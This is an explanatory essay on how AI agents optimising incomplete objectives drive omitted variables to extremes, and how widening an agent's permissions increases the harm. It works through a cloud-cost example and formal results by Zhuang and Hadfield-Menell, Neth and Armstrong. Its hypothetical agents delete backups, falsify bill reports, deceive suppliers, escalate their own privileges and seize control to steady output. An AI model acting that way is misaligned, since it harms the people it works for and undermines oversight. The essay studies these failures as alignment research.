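# Incomplete objectives and the growing reach of AI agents

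## What is an incomplete objective, and what is an agent's reach?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Most current agents combine a large language model with a harness, the ordinary code that controls when the model runs and connects it to tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. An agent's objective is its goal in the form the agent receives it, which may be an instruction in plain English, a training score or a number to reduce.

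An objective is incomplete when it leaves out something that the person who set it cares about. Almost every objective is incomplete, and usually this does no harm. But some AI researchers have long argued that harm becomes likely once an agent pursues such an objective hard enough and can change enough of the world while doing so.

### The cloud bill

A company pays a cloud provider $40,000 a month for servers, databases and storage. The finance director tells an office agent to cut the bill. The bill includes backups of the company's data, spare servers that are idle for most of the day but keep the website fast when many customers arrive at once, and test machines on which colleagues try out unfinished software. The director would be angry to lose any of these but did not think to say so.

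Agents routinely do this kind of work. *Tev* (2026), a paper on building long practice tasks for agents, includes one in which the agent plays a cost analyst. The agent receives an inventory of 220 virtual servers, 80 databases and 130 storage areas, along with usage figures for each, a price list and a picture of a billing dashboard. It has to find the waste in the data files and three more items of waste that appear only in the picture.

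A variable here is any aspect of the world that can take different values and that someone may care about, such as the size of the bill, the number of backup copies, or the seconds a customer waits for a page. If *n* variables matter to the director, a state of the world is a list of their values (*s*₁, …, *sₙ*). True utility is a function *U*(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*) that ranks states by everything the director cares about. The agent instead works to a simpler function, the proxy *Û*(*s*₁, …, *sₖ*), where *k* is smaller than *n*. In this example, *k* is 1 and the proxy is the bill with a minus sign in front. The remaining *n* − *k* variables, including backups, are the omitted variables.

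In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls a proxy of this sort a subset proxy. He distinguishes it from a tradeoff proxy, which includes every variable but weighs them against each other wrongly. The company would have a tradeoff proxy if it scored its agent on the bill, the backups, the speed and the test machines together, but counted a lost backup as a ten-cent loss. The distinction makes sense even if nobody can write down true utility, and Neth assumes that nobody can. He also points out that the numbers are partly arbitrary, since multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ranking. For the cloud bill, it is enough that the director would rather pay $38,000 with backups than $35,000 without.

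The director could have given a fuller instruction, but only up to a point. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue that no request can list all its exceptions. They illustrate this with an old joke from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and the truthful answer is yes, in the cells of the eggplant. People understand each other because a competent listener infers the rest from context. A language model may infer it too, in which case the objective it pursues is fuller than the instruction it received. How much models infer is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

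### Three levels of reach

An agent's reach is the set of variables it can change and how far it can change each one. The same agent, given the same instruction about the same bill, can have very different reach depending on what the company connects it to.

| The agent may | Omitted variables it can change | Omitted variables beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Read bills and usage records, and write a report | None directly; any that a person changes on its advice | Backups, response speed, test machines, contracts, dealings with suppliers |
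| Also start, stop, resize and delete servers and storage | Backups, response speed, test machines, old logs that an auditor may ask for | Contracts, dealings with suppliers |
| Also send email and sign contracts | All of those above, plus freedom to change supplier, future spending commitments, the privacy of usage data, the honesty of what the company tells suppliers, colleagues' time | Staff pay, product prices, whatever needs another system or another signature |

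At the read-only level, the example is close to a real system. *FinOps Agent* (Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built at IBM Research, that answers questions about cloud spending and recommends savings. Its six data queries return information such as lists of applications, unusual charges and proposals for smaller servers, and none of them changes anything. The data can still leave out something important. The record that proposes a smaller server gives the server's current use, the recommended size and the estimated saving, but not how quickly the website would respond afterwards. A different record, for pending actions, does have fields for risk and importance to the business. A director who approves the proposals without reading them will slow the website down as surely as an agent with its own permissions would. Read-only access does, however, leave a person between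 the proposal and the change who might notice the omission.

Once the agent has permission to change servers, that person is no longer involved. The instruction is the same, but backups, speed and test machines have all moved to the next column of the table.

Access to email and contracts lets an agent affect other kinds of variables. Cloud providers sell discounts in return for a commitment to keep spending, and the IBM agent retrieves proposals for such commitments. An agent that can sign one can lower this month's bill by giving up some of the company's freedom to leave the provider. An agent with email can press colleagues to hand over their machines, or bluff a supplier. Schneier and Raghavan imagine an agent that, told to save money on a phone plan, cancels the plan or tricks someone else into paying for it, and another that seeks a refund for a toaster by sending the shop a legal threat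 on fake letterhead. These invented cases illustrate which variables an agent could affect, but they aren't evidence of how often it would do so.

Variables differ in whether the objective names them and whether the agent's tools and permissions let it change them. The objective names the bill but omits the supplier contract and the backups. At the server level, the backups are within the agent's reach and the contract is not. A side effect is a change to an omitted variable that the task did not call for, so only variables that are omitted and within reach, like the backups, can suffer one. The task can also call for changes to omitted variables. The director presumably wanted the agent to delete a test machine that nobody has opened for a year, but deleting one that holds a colleague's only copy of a week's work is a side effect.

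### Reach, skill and effort

Reach is distinct from how powerful an agent is in general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come close to merging the two. They compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and find that all include a property they call efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. They grade efficacy from observation only up to comprehensive impact, and also by whether the environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that a human has to carry out whatever the agent proposes. For example, they contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them. They also observe that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools, as the table above shows. But efficacy combines what an agent can do with how much its surroundings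 matter to people, and the cloud account doesn't clearly fit any of the three environments. Deleting a backup doesn't require a human to carry it out and can't be undone by a reset, as it could be in a simulation, but it hardly counts as handling a tangible object.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, more cleanly separates a system's capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use) from the affordances and permissions that people give it. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. An agent may have the technical means to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission to post but no connection to the site. Affordances and permissions together can be called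 the agent's granted reach. Its exercised reach is what it changes in practice.

An agent's exercised reach can be smaller or larger than the reach it was granted. An agent with full control of the servers may resize only two of them. But the *Playbook* warns that permission to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can let a system raise its own privileges, and an agent that finds and uses a colleague's password has also gone beyond what the company granted. Skill therefore affects exercised reach, but it is not the same as reach. Even a clumsy agent can delete the backups if it has permission to delete storage, whereas a highly skilled agent with read-only access would first have to break out of its restrictions or persuade someone to help.

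How hard an agent optimizes is separate from its permissions and skill. The same agent can search much further for savings if it is told to make a bill as low as possible than if it is told to find $2,000 of savings and stop.

Reach has to include distance as well as a count of variables. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this point while discussing empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has two options, so its empowerment is at most one bit, the same as if the button switched off a desk lamp.

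### Omitting a variable and faking one

The agent could also make the bill look smaller than it is by editing the spreadsheet that the director reads or leaving a late invoice out of the total. The provider would still invoice $40,000 while the report showed $25,000, so the agent would have falsified the variable that the objective names. Deleting the backups is a different failure because it would actually reduce the invoice to $25,000. The agent would then have achieved its objective by sacrificing a variable that the objective omits.

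Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction with an imaginary cleaning robot. They call it a negative side effect when the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and reward hacking when the robot switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. The two problems need different remedies. Checking the report against the provider's invoice would catch the fake bill but would not help with the backups, because the invoice in that case is accurate.

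Some cases are hard to classify. If the agent moves charges to another department's account, the director's bill does fall, but the company's total does not. The type of failure depends on whether the director meant the department's bill or the company's.

### The argument in two claims

The best-known short statement of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if someone cares about one of those variables. For backups, the extreme is the lowest possible value, no copies at all. Russell does not claim that this always happens, or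 that it does harm when nobody cares about the variable.

Russell compared this with the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. In Ovid's telling, Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and is delighted until his food turns to gold too. His wish named one variable, gold, and omitted others, such as food. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the same story and treats the wish as an incomplete statement of what Midas wanted. The story also illustrates reach, because the gift changed everything Midas touched and nothing else. It illustrates optimization less well, because nothing in the myth searches for the easiest way to make gold.

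Amodei and colleagues describe the engineering form of the problem as "negative side effects." In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even for a tiny gain, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and listing every such thing in advance may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) concludes more broadly that giving machines a fixed objective becomes untenable in real applications because people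 cannot specify objectives completely and correctly.

Both early statements also contain a thought about reach. Russell's piece singles out a capable decision maker with a connection to the internet, to billions of screens and to most infrastructure. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be much likelier in complex environments, and they contrast systems that only make recommendations with systems that control things directly, whose harms people may be unable to correct. It helps to take the two thoughts apart:

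1. Optimizing an incomplete objective pushes the omitted variables within the agent's reach to extreme values.
2. Widening an agent's reach brings more omitted variables into play.

Russell was replying to Jaron Lanier, whose argument in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) implies that reach accounts for nearly all of the danger. Lanier asks the reader to picture cheap, printable assassination drones, sent out in one case by teenagers or terrorists and in another by an AI program. He argues that the problem is the actuator, the part that touches the physical world, and that it would remain even if the process behind the drones were random. This is persuasive for drones, since a drone built to kill does harm whoever directs it, but much less so for the cloud account. A random process with permission to change servers would occasionally delete a backup, and about as often make an unnecessary extra copy.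 An agent minimizing the bill has a reason to delete backups but no reason to copy them. If the first claim is right, the objective determines the direction of the damage, and reach determines how much is exposed to it.

Either claim could be false while the other is true. If agents with wide permissions trimmed the obvious waste and then stopped, a great deal would be exposed to harm but little of it harmed, and the first claim would be false of the agents people really use. If every new permission came with a fuller objective, so that the director who lets the agent delete storage also tells it to keep the backups, reach would grow without taking in more omitted variables, and the second claim would be false. The two claims also require different evidence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems about the first in a mathematical model of an agent with limited resources. Testing the second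 requires observing what people connect their agents to and what they remember to tell them.

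## Why would pursuing some variables push the others to extremes?

The agent in the cloud example deletes backups because storing them costs money. If storage were free, an agent whose only goal is a lower bill would have no reason to delete them. Russell's warning about extreme values depends on this kind of link, where the variable in the objective and the variable left out of it use the same limited resource, so having less of one leaves room for more of the other.

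### The exchange argument

Suppose the agent reports that it has cut the bill as far as possible, but one backup copy is left. The report is wrong, because deleting that copy would save a few more dollars. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this observation. They describe the world's limits with a cost function *C* of all the variables, and a state is feasible only if *C* ≤ 0. They assume that *C* rises whenever any variable rises, so more of any good thing leaves less room for the others.

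If a feasible state leaves an omitted variable above its floor, the lowest value it can reach, then lowering that variable slightly frees part of the budget, which the agent can spend on raising a named variable. The new state is also feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so the original state did not maximize the proxy. The proxy can therefore be maximized only in a state where every omitted variable is at its floor.

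However small δ is, an agent that optimizes fully will give up a backup to save a cent. It doesn't have to be hostile to backups or even know about them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. All four depend on the same limited user attention and screen space, which the example represents by requiring the squares of their values to add up to no more than 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, the agent maximizes the proxy by raising those two to about 7.07 and letting the other two fall to zero, which lowers true utility to about 14.1. Along the way, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops as the agent keeps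 moving attention away from diversity and well-being.

The agent looks for the value of an omitted variable that uses the fewest resources, which need not be the worst value. Because the formula squares community well-being, −3 uses as much attention as +3, so the agent would stop at zero even if it could go lower. Backups are different because fewer copies always use fewer resources.

Sometimes the omitted variable is itself a resource the agent can use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a toy universe of several regions, each a string of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in every region except one, to which it is indifferent. If at least *m* bits elsewhere start as 0, every optimal strategy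 burns all or all but one of the bits in that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that even an agent that cares somewhat about the region will take its resources if they add more utility elsewhere than the region's condition could ever be worth to the agent.

### Two variables and a lower floor

Neth gives a simple example. Someone cares about two variables, *x* and *y*, such as happiness and beauty, and their true utility is *x* + *y*. The variables must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. The best state splits the budget evenly, so 2^*x* and 2^*y* each equal 10. Both variables are then log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and total utility is about 6.64.

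Now suppose the proxy is *x* alone. The agent pushes *y* down to zero, where it uses only one unit of the budget (2⁰ = 1), and spends the other 19 on *x*. That makes both *x* and the total equal to log₂ 19, or about 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, the agent has made it worse.

Neth keeps the floor of *y* at zero. Lowering it extends the example, and the same formula gives the results:

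| Floor of *y* | Highest possible *x* | True utility, *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, *x* gains about 0.07 and *y* loses 10. The agent gives up roughly 135 units of *y* for each unit of *x* because *y* doesn't enter its objective. However far *y* falls, *x* cannot exceed log₂ 20, about 4.32, and most of the possible gain came before *y* reached zero.

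A lower floor is one way to represent wider reach. Suppose another team at the company keeps a monthly archive that the agent can't delete. That archive is the agent's floor for backups. If the company gives the agent permission to delete it, the floor drops to zero copies, while the bill may drop by only a few dollars. So wider reach can multiply the harm while barely improving the proxy, and a director who watches only the bill would hardly notice a difference.

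The shape of the limit determines how lopsided the trade becomes. If the limit were a straight line, *x* + *y* ≤ 6.64, each unit taken from *y* would add one unit to *x*, and the total would stay at 6.64 wherever the floor was. Neth's limit is a curve along which each further cut to *y* adds less to *x* than the one before. Cost cutting often has similar diminishing returns. Shutting down the first idle server may save hundreds of dollars a month, while deleting the last old log file may save a few cents.

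### When the mechanism fails

The exchange argument applies only if *x* and *y* draw on a shared resource. If each could rise to 4 regardless of the other, the agent would raise *x* to 4 and gain nothing by lowering *y*. It might still change *y* by accident, but the objective would not push *y* in any particular direction. Much the same holds when taking the resource would use up more than it yields. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an indifferent agent leaves a region alone under that condition. They doubt that stripping the Earth's biosphere would use up more than it yielded for a very powerful agent, given how much surplus people already get from it. The condition is much easier to meet for an office agent with narrow permissions.

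The mechanism also has no effect while some of the resource is unused. At (2, 2), Neth's world uses only 8 of its 20 units, so an agent can raise *x* from 2 to 4 without changing *y*, and true utility rises from 4 to 6. After that, the agent can raise *x* further only by cutting *y*. If it continues to the end, true utility finishes at 4.25 with the floor at zero, slightly above where it started, and at −5.68 with the floor at −10. Spare resources therefore only delay the trade-off unless the agent has a reason to stop early, in which case they can prevent it.

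Some omitted variables improve along with the named one. Deleting customer records that the company no longer needs lowers the storage bill and also protects the customers' privacy, even if nobody asked for that. In such cases, the assumption that every good thing uses up some of the budget is false.

An omitted variable can also go to an extreme without doing harm. Neth gives a case in which true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, with neither variable able to fall below zero. The agent drives *x* to zero and *y* to 5, which also maximizes true utility because a unit of *y* is worth twice as much as a unit of *x*. Similarly, the director presumably would not mind having no idle servers if no customer will ever need them.

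### Tasks that compete for effort

Economists found the same problem in designing wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests measure. In the paper's model, which side is right depends on whether putting more effort into the tested skills makes teaching the others harder or easier for the teacher.

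The teacher chooses an effort *t*₁ on basic skills, which the school can measure, and an effort *t*₂ on higher-order thinking, which it can't. The teacher's personal cost, *c*(*t*₁, *t*₂), depends on both. People often like their work up to a point, so the teacher does some of the second task without being paid for it and stops where a little more would become a burden. *c*₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and *c*₂₂ is the rate at which the second task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task. If a bonus leads the teacher to increase *t*₁ by one unit, *t*₂ changes by −*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂.

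When *c*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. When it is negative, they are complements, and the reward increases effort on both. An hour that a teacher spends drilling arithmetic may leave less energy for discussion, or it may make a discussion of statistics easier to run. The best bonus for the first task is (*B*₁ − *B*₂*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂) divided by a positive term that allows for risk and noisy measurement, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from higher-order thinking, the school should offer a bonus only when the hour gained is worth more than the half hour lost.

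Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without effort on those. The best contract of the kind they study then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would make the builder focus entirely on the deadline. With a fixed wage, the builder works until the work stops being agreeable and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such willingness, since it acts only to raise its proxy.

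They also treat restrictions on what workers may do as a substitute for bonuses. An employer should limit outside activities most strictly where the work inside the firm is hard to measure, which is the economic counterpart of limiting an agent's reach. They cite fast-food chains as evidence that firms behave as the model predicts. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of similar stores owned by the chain typically received no bonus on sales or profit. This is consistent with a chain trying to keep its managers from neglecting the store's long-term value, though the pay figures don't show that any manager neglected it.

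Research on AI has used both parts of this result. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on it to explain how AI agents shift their effort toward what an evaluation measures. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares substitutes and complements with the limits on which combinations of qualities a model's output can have. Predicting the damage from an incomplete objective requires knowing both which variables it omits and which of those compete with the named ones.

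### A target of fifteen widgets

So far the agent has maximized the named variable. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) objects that Russell's claim is much less obvious when the goal is modest. He imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the universe yields 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximizes widgets has a reason to take over the universe. An AI with a target of 15 can apparently adopt the efficient methods and leave everything else alone.

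Armstrong then answers the objection. Let *v* be the number of widgets, and let the agent's utility be −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Output varies from day to day, so the agent cares about the average of the squared error. Writing E for the average and expanding the square gives

E[(*v* − 15)²] = E[*v*²] − 30E[*v*] + 225 = Var(*v*) + (E[*v*] − 15)².

The last term is the squared bias, the squared distance between average output and the target. Efficient methods can bring it to zero, but the variance remains. To reduce the variance further, the agent could build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who might interfere. The modest target therefore leads the agent to pursue an extreme one, a variance far lower than any ordinary factory achieves.

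The algebra is correct, but the possible gain is small. Suppose the factory already averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is then 4, so even perfect control of the world could improve the agent's score by at most 4 points. Suppose also that if the agent tried to seize control and failed, people would shut the factory, leaving zero widgets and a squared error of 225. Even if success made output perfectly steady, the attempt would improve the agent's expected score only if the chance of failure were below 4/225, or about 1.8 percent. By contrast, an agent that maximizes the number of widgets would accept almost any chance of failure if it could gamble on 10⁶⁰ widgets instead of taking a certain 15.

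The ceiling is higher when the ordinary situation is risky. For example, a 5 percent chance that a rival or an accident will stop production adds about 11 points to the expected squared error. One reader of Armstrong's post made the related point that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to guard against rivals who might take over.

Armstrong's answer therefore matters mainly when control is easy, and an agent's permissions can make it easy. Suppose the finance director asks for a bill of $36,000 every month instead of the lowest possible bill. The bill varies with website traffic. An agent that controls the servers can steady it by capping the number of spare machines, but customers will then wait longer on the busiest days. The agent needs no more power than the company has already granted, and it sacrifices a variable the objective omitted, waiting time, to meet a target that sounded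 harmless.

If taking control has no downside by the agent's own measure, even a tiny gain is enough reason to do it. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still do better by becoming more certain of the count. At 99.9 percent certainty, it can gain at most one part in a thousand this way, but it would gain nothing by stopping.

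One way to avoid this is to have the agent accept any plan that passes a threshold, a rule the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Extra certainty beyond the threshold then has no value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not convinced that this is safe, because building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal would also pass. They show that the rule allows a dangerous plan, not that the agent would choose it. The choice depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds first, and resizing two servers is usually an easier plan to find than building a new AI.

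A modest target also gives no protection if the agent fails to keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to hold a quantity near a set level for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often behaved sensibly at first and then drove one far past its level. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more until the second quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Near the end, a single addition of 325 units earned it 325 points and a penalty of about 110,000.

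An incomplete objective can't explain that run, because the instructions named both quantities and the model saw the penalties at every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own earlier actions, among other possible causes. Both models are far weaker than current agents, so the runs are weak evidence of how often this happens now. But they show an agent overshooting a bounded target it had been holding, with nothing to gain from the excess.

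## When is optimizing an incomplete objective guaranteed to do harm?

Driving an omitted variable to its floor does harm only if that floor is bad. If another team's archive would serve as a good backup, the director loses little when the agent deletes every copy it can. The exchange argument therefore establishes where the omitted variables end up, but not whether anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem that guarantees harm in some cases, depending on how the things people value trade off against each other and how low the floors are.

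### The model

In the model, a person can change the world only through a robot. A state *s* lists the values of *L* variables that matter to the person. The person's true utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in every variable, so more of any one is better if the others stay the same. Something people want less of, such as waiting time, has to enter with a minus sign.

The cost function *C* is also continuous, and it rises with every variable. A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no variable *i* is below its floor, *b*ᵢ. The world starts in a feasible state, *s*⁽⁰⁾.

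The person gives the robot a proxy *Û* on *J* of the variables, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path. If *f*(*t*) is the rate of change at time *t*, the state at that time is

*s*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *s*⁽⁰⁾ + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*v*) d*v*.

Every state on the robot's path must be feasible, and the proxy score must approach its highest feasible value over time. The robot may otherwise take any route at any speed, so the theorems don't depend on its algorithm.

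### Theorem 1: omitted variables end at their floors

If the path converges to a state *s**, then every omitted variable is at its floor in *s** (Theorem 1). The proof is the exchange argument. If an omitted variable *i* were above its floor, the robot could lower it by a small ε and, because *C* is continuous and strictly increasing, raise some named variable *j* by a small δ without leaving the feasible set. The new state would score higher than *s**, which is impossible because the robot's score approaches the highest feasible score.

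This proof doesn't use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that the person doesn't value and uses only because it usually correlates with something they do value. If a university cares about research quality but rewards citations, quality is an omitted variable, and fully optimizing citations drives quality to its minimum despite the correlation that made citations look like a good measure.

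The theorem assumes that the path converges. A robot could instead move forever among states with equally good scores, for example by trading ad revenue for engagement and back. Even then, if the feasible set is bounded, the omitted variables would fall towards their lower bounds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the end state may even be optimal, as in the earlier case with true utility *x* + 2*y*. Neth observes that Theorem 1 implies harm only with the further premise that it is bad for all the omitted variables to be at their floors.

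### Theorem 2: when the loss has no limit

Let *u* be any level of utility, such as today's level or one so low that nobody would accept it. Optimization is *u*-costly if, on every path that meets the two requirements, true utility eventually reaches *u* or lower and stays there.

The theorem also requires the set of states that are both affordable (*C*(*s*) ≤ 0) and good enough (*U*(*s*) ≥ *u*) to be compact for every *u*. In ordinary space, a compact set contains its own boundary and fits inside some finite box. Neither requirement alone keeps the set bounded, since a variable can fall without limit and stay affordable, or rise without limit and stay desirable. Loosely, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. The floors are not part of this condition and enter separately.

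Theorem 2 can now be written out:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*} is compact for every *u*

if and only if

for every *u*, every proxy *Û* on *J* < *L* variables and every omitted variable *i*, there is a number *B* such that optimization is *u*-costly whenever *b*ᵢ < *B*.

One first chooses how bad an outcome to consider, then asks how low the floor must be to guarantee it. Neth's two-variable world, with true utility *x* + *y* and the limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, meets the compactness condition. Neither variable can exceed 4.32, so in any state with utility of at least 0, both lie between −4.32 and 4.32. If the proxy is *x*, a floor for *y* below about −4.32 guarantees that utility ends below 0. To guarantee that it ends below −100, the floor must be below about −104.32. A world whose floors are all close to the present state also meets the compactness condition, but the theorem then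 does not guarantee any loss.

The proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1. Fix *u*, a proxy and an omitted variable *i*, and call a state acceptable if its utility is at least *u*. If no feasible state is acceptable, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. If the floor of *i* is low enough, we can lower *i* slightly in that state and raise a named variable. The result is feasible and has a higher score than any acceptable state. The robot's score approaches the highest feasible score, so it eventually stays above the highest acceptable score, and every state the robot visits from then on is unacceptable.

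Conversely, suppose the condition fails at some *u*. Then some variable can go to plus or minus infinity through feasible states whose true utility is at least *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use those states to construct a proxy and a route along which the proxy score rises as high as it can while true utility keeps returning to *u* or better. Harm is therefore no longer guaranteed, but other proxies in the same world may still lead to disaster.

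An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper restated Theorem 2 in plain prose as saying that moving arbitrarily far does unlimited damage unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without unlimited damage. The restatement is fair, and it is close to a tautology, but the theorem is still useful because it separates two facts that one would have to establish about a real case, the shape of the trade-offs and how low the floors are.

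### Which trade-offs qualify?

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test. They define the sensitivity of variable *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is roughly the utility that one more unit of budget buys when the robot spends it on *i*. In Neth's world, the two sensitivities are equal at the best state. At the corner where *x* is 4.25 and *y* is 0, a unit of budget does 19 times as much good when spent on *y* as on *x*. An agent that maximizes *x* spends it on *x* anyway.

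Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are enough for compactness:

1. The sensitivity of each variable never rises as the variable rises, and tends to zero.
2. *U* and *C* are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one variable apiece.
3. Each variable costs at least some fixed amount η > 0 per unit, at every level.

These conditions suffice because they make utility fall without limit if the state keeps moving in a fixed direction. Some variables have to fall to offset the ones that rise, since otherwise the third condition makes costs grow until the state is infeasible. Each unit of budget used on the rising variables adds less and less utility, while each unit taken from the falling ones removes at least as much as before. Past some point, every further step therefore loses at least a fixed amount of utility.

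The curvature can come from people's values as well as from the budget. For example, the budget can have a straight edge, *x* + *y* ≤ 0, while true utility is −2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), so that each unit lost lowers utility twice as much as the one before. All three conditions hold. The best state is (0, 0), with a utility of −2. An agent that maximizes *x* ends with a utility of about −32 if the floor of *y* is −5, and about −1,024 if the floor is −10. If true utility is instead *x* + *y*, the first condition fails because the sensitivity is 1 everywhere, which is why optimizing under the straight-line limit did no harm earlier.

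The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Neth's world, lowering *y* frees less and less budget as *y* falls, which violates the third condition, but the world is still compact.

### The recommendation system as a calculation

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, true utility is the sum of four variables whose squares may add up to at most 100. For a given sum of squares, a sum is largest when its terms are equal, so if the proxy is the sum of *m* of the four variables, the robot sets each of those to 10/√*m* and leaves the others at zero. True utility is then 10√*m*, which is 20 when the proxy includes all four variables, 17.32 when it includes three, 14.14 when it includes two and 10 when it includes one.

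The path the system takes is more informative than its end point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it starts with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. Suppose those two start at 6, while revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in the proxy, start at 2. The robot first raises revenue and engagement quality by using up the spare attention, then raises them further by lowering diversity and well-being.

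| Each named variable | Each omitted variable | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot can triple the proxy score, from 4 to 12, and leave the designer much better off than at the start. Even at 14, the designer is no worse off overall. The net loss comes entirely from the last one percent of the score.

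Strictly, this example doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as one that does. The model requires cost to keep falling as a variable falls, but the cost here is a sum of squares, which rises again below zero. The robot therefore stops lowering a variable at zero, so true utility can't end below 10, whatever weights the proxy gives to the variables it names. Optimizing the proxy still does harm if true utility starts above its end point, but the harm is limited.

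A small change brings the example under the general theorem. Replace the squares with powers of two, so that 2^*s*₁ + 2^*s*₂ + 2^*s*₃ + 2^*s*₄ may be at most 128. The best state is still (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. The final column now keeps falling:

| Floor of both omitted variables | Final true utility, squares | Final true utility, powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.56 | 15.81 |
| 0 | 14.14 | 11.95 |
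| −5 | 14.14 | 2.00 |
| −20 | 14.14 | −28.00 |

The mathematics doesn't determine which column is closer to a real recommendation system. That depends on whether the ranking can keep increasing revenue by actively damaging a community, or can only neglect the community.

### Where reach enters

The model has no separate term for reach. Instead, a new permission can lower a floor, as it did for the monthly archive, and better tools can loosen the cost function, which enlarges the feasible set.

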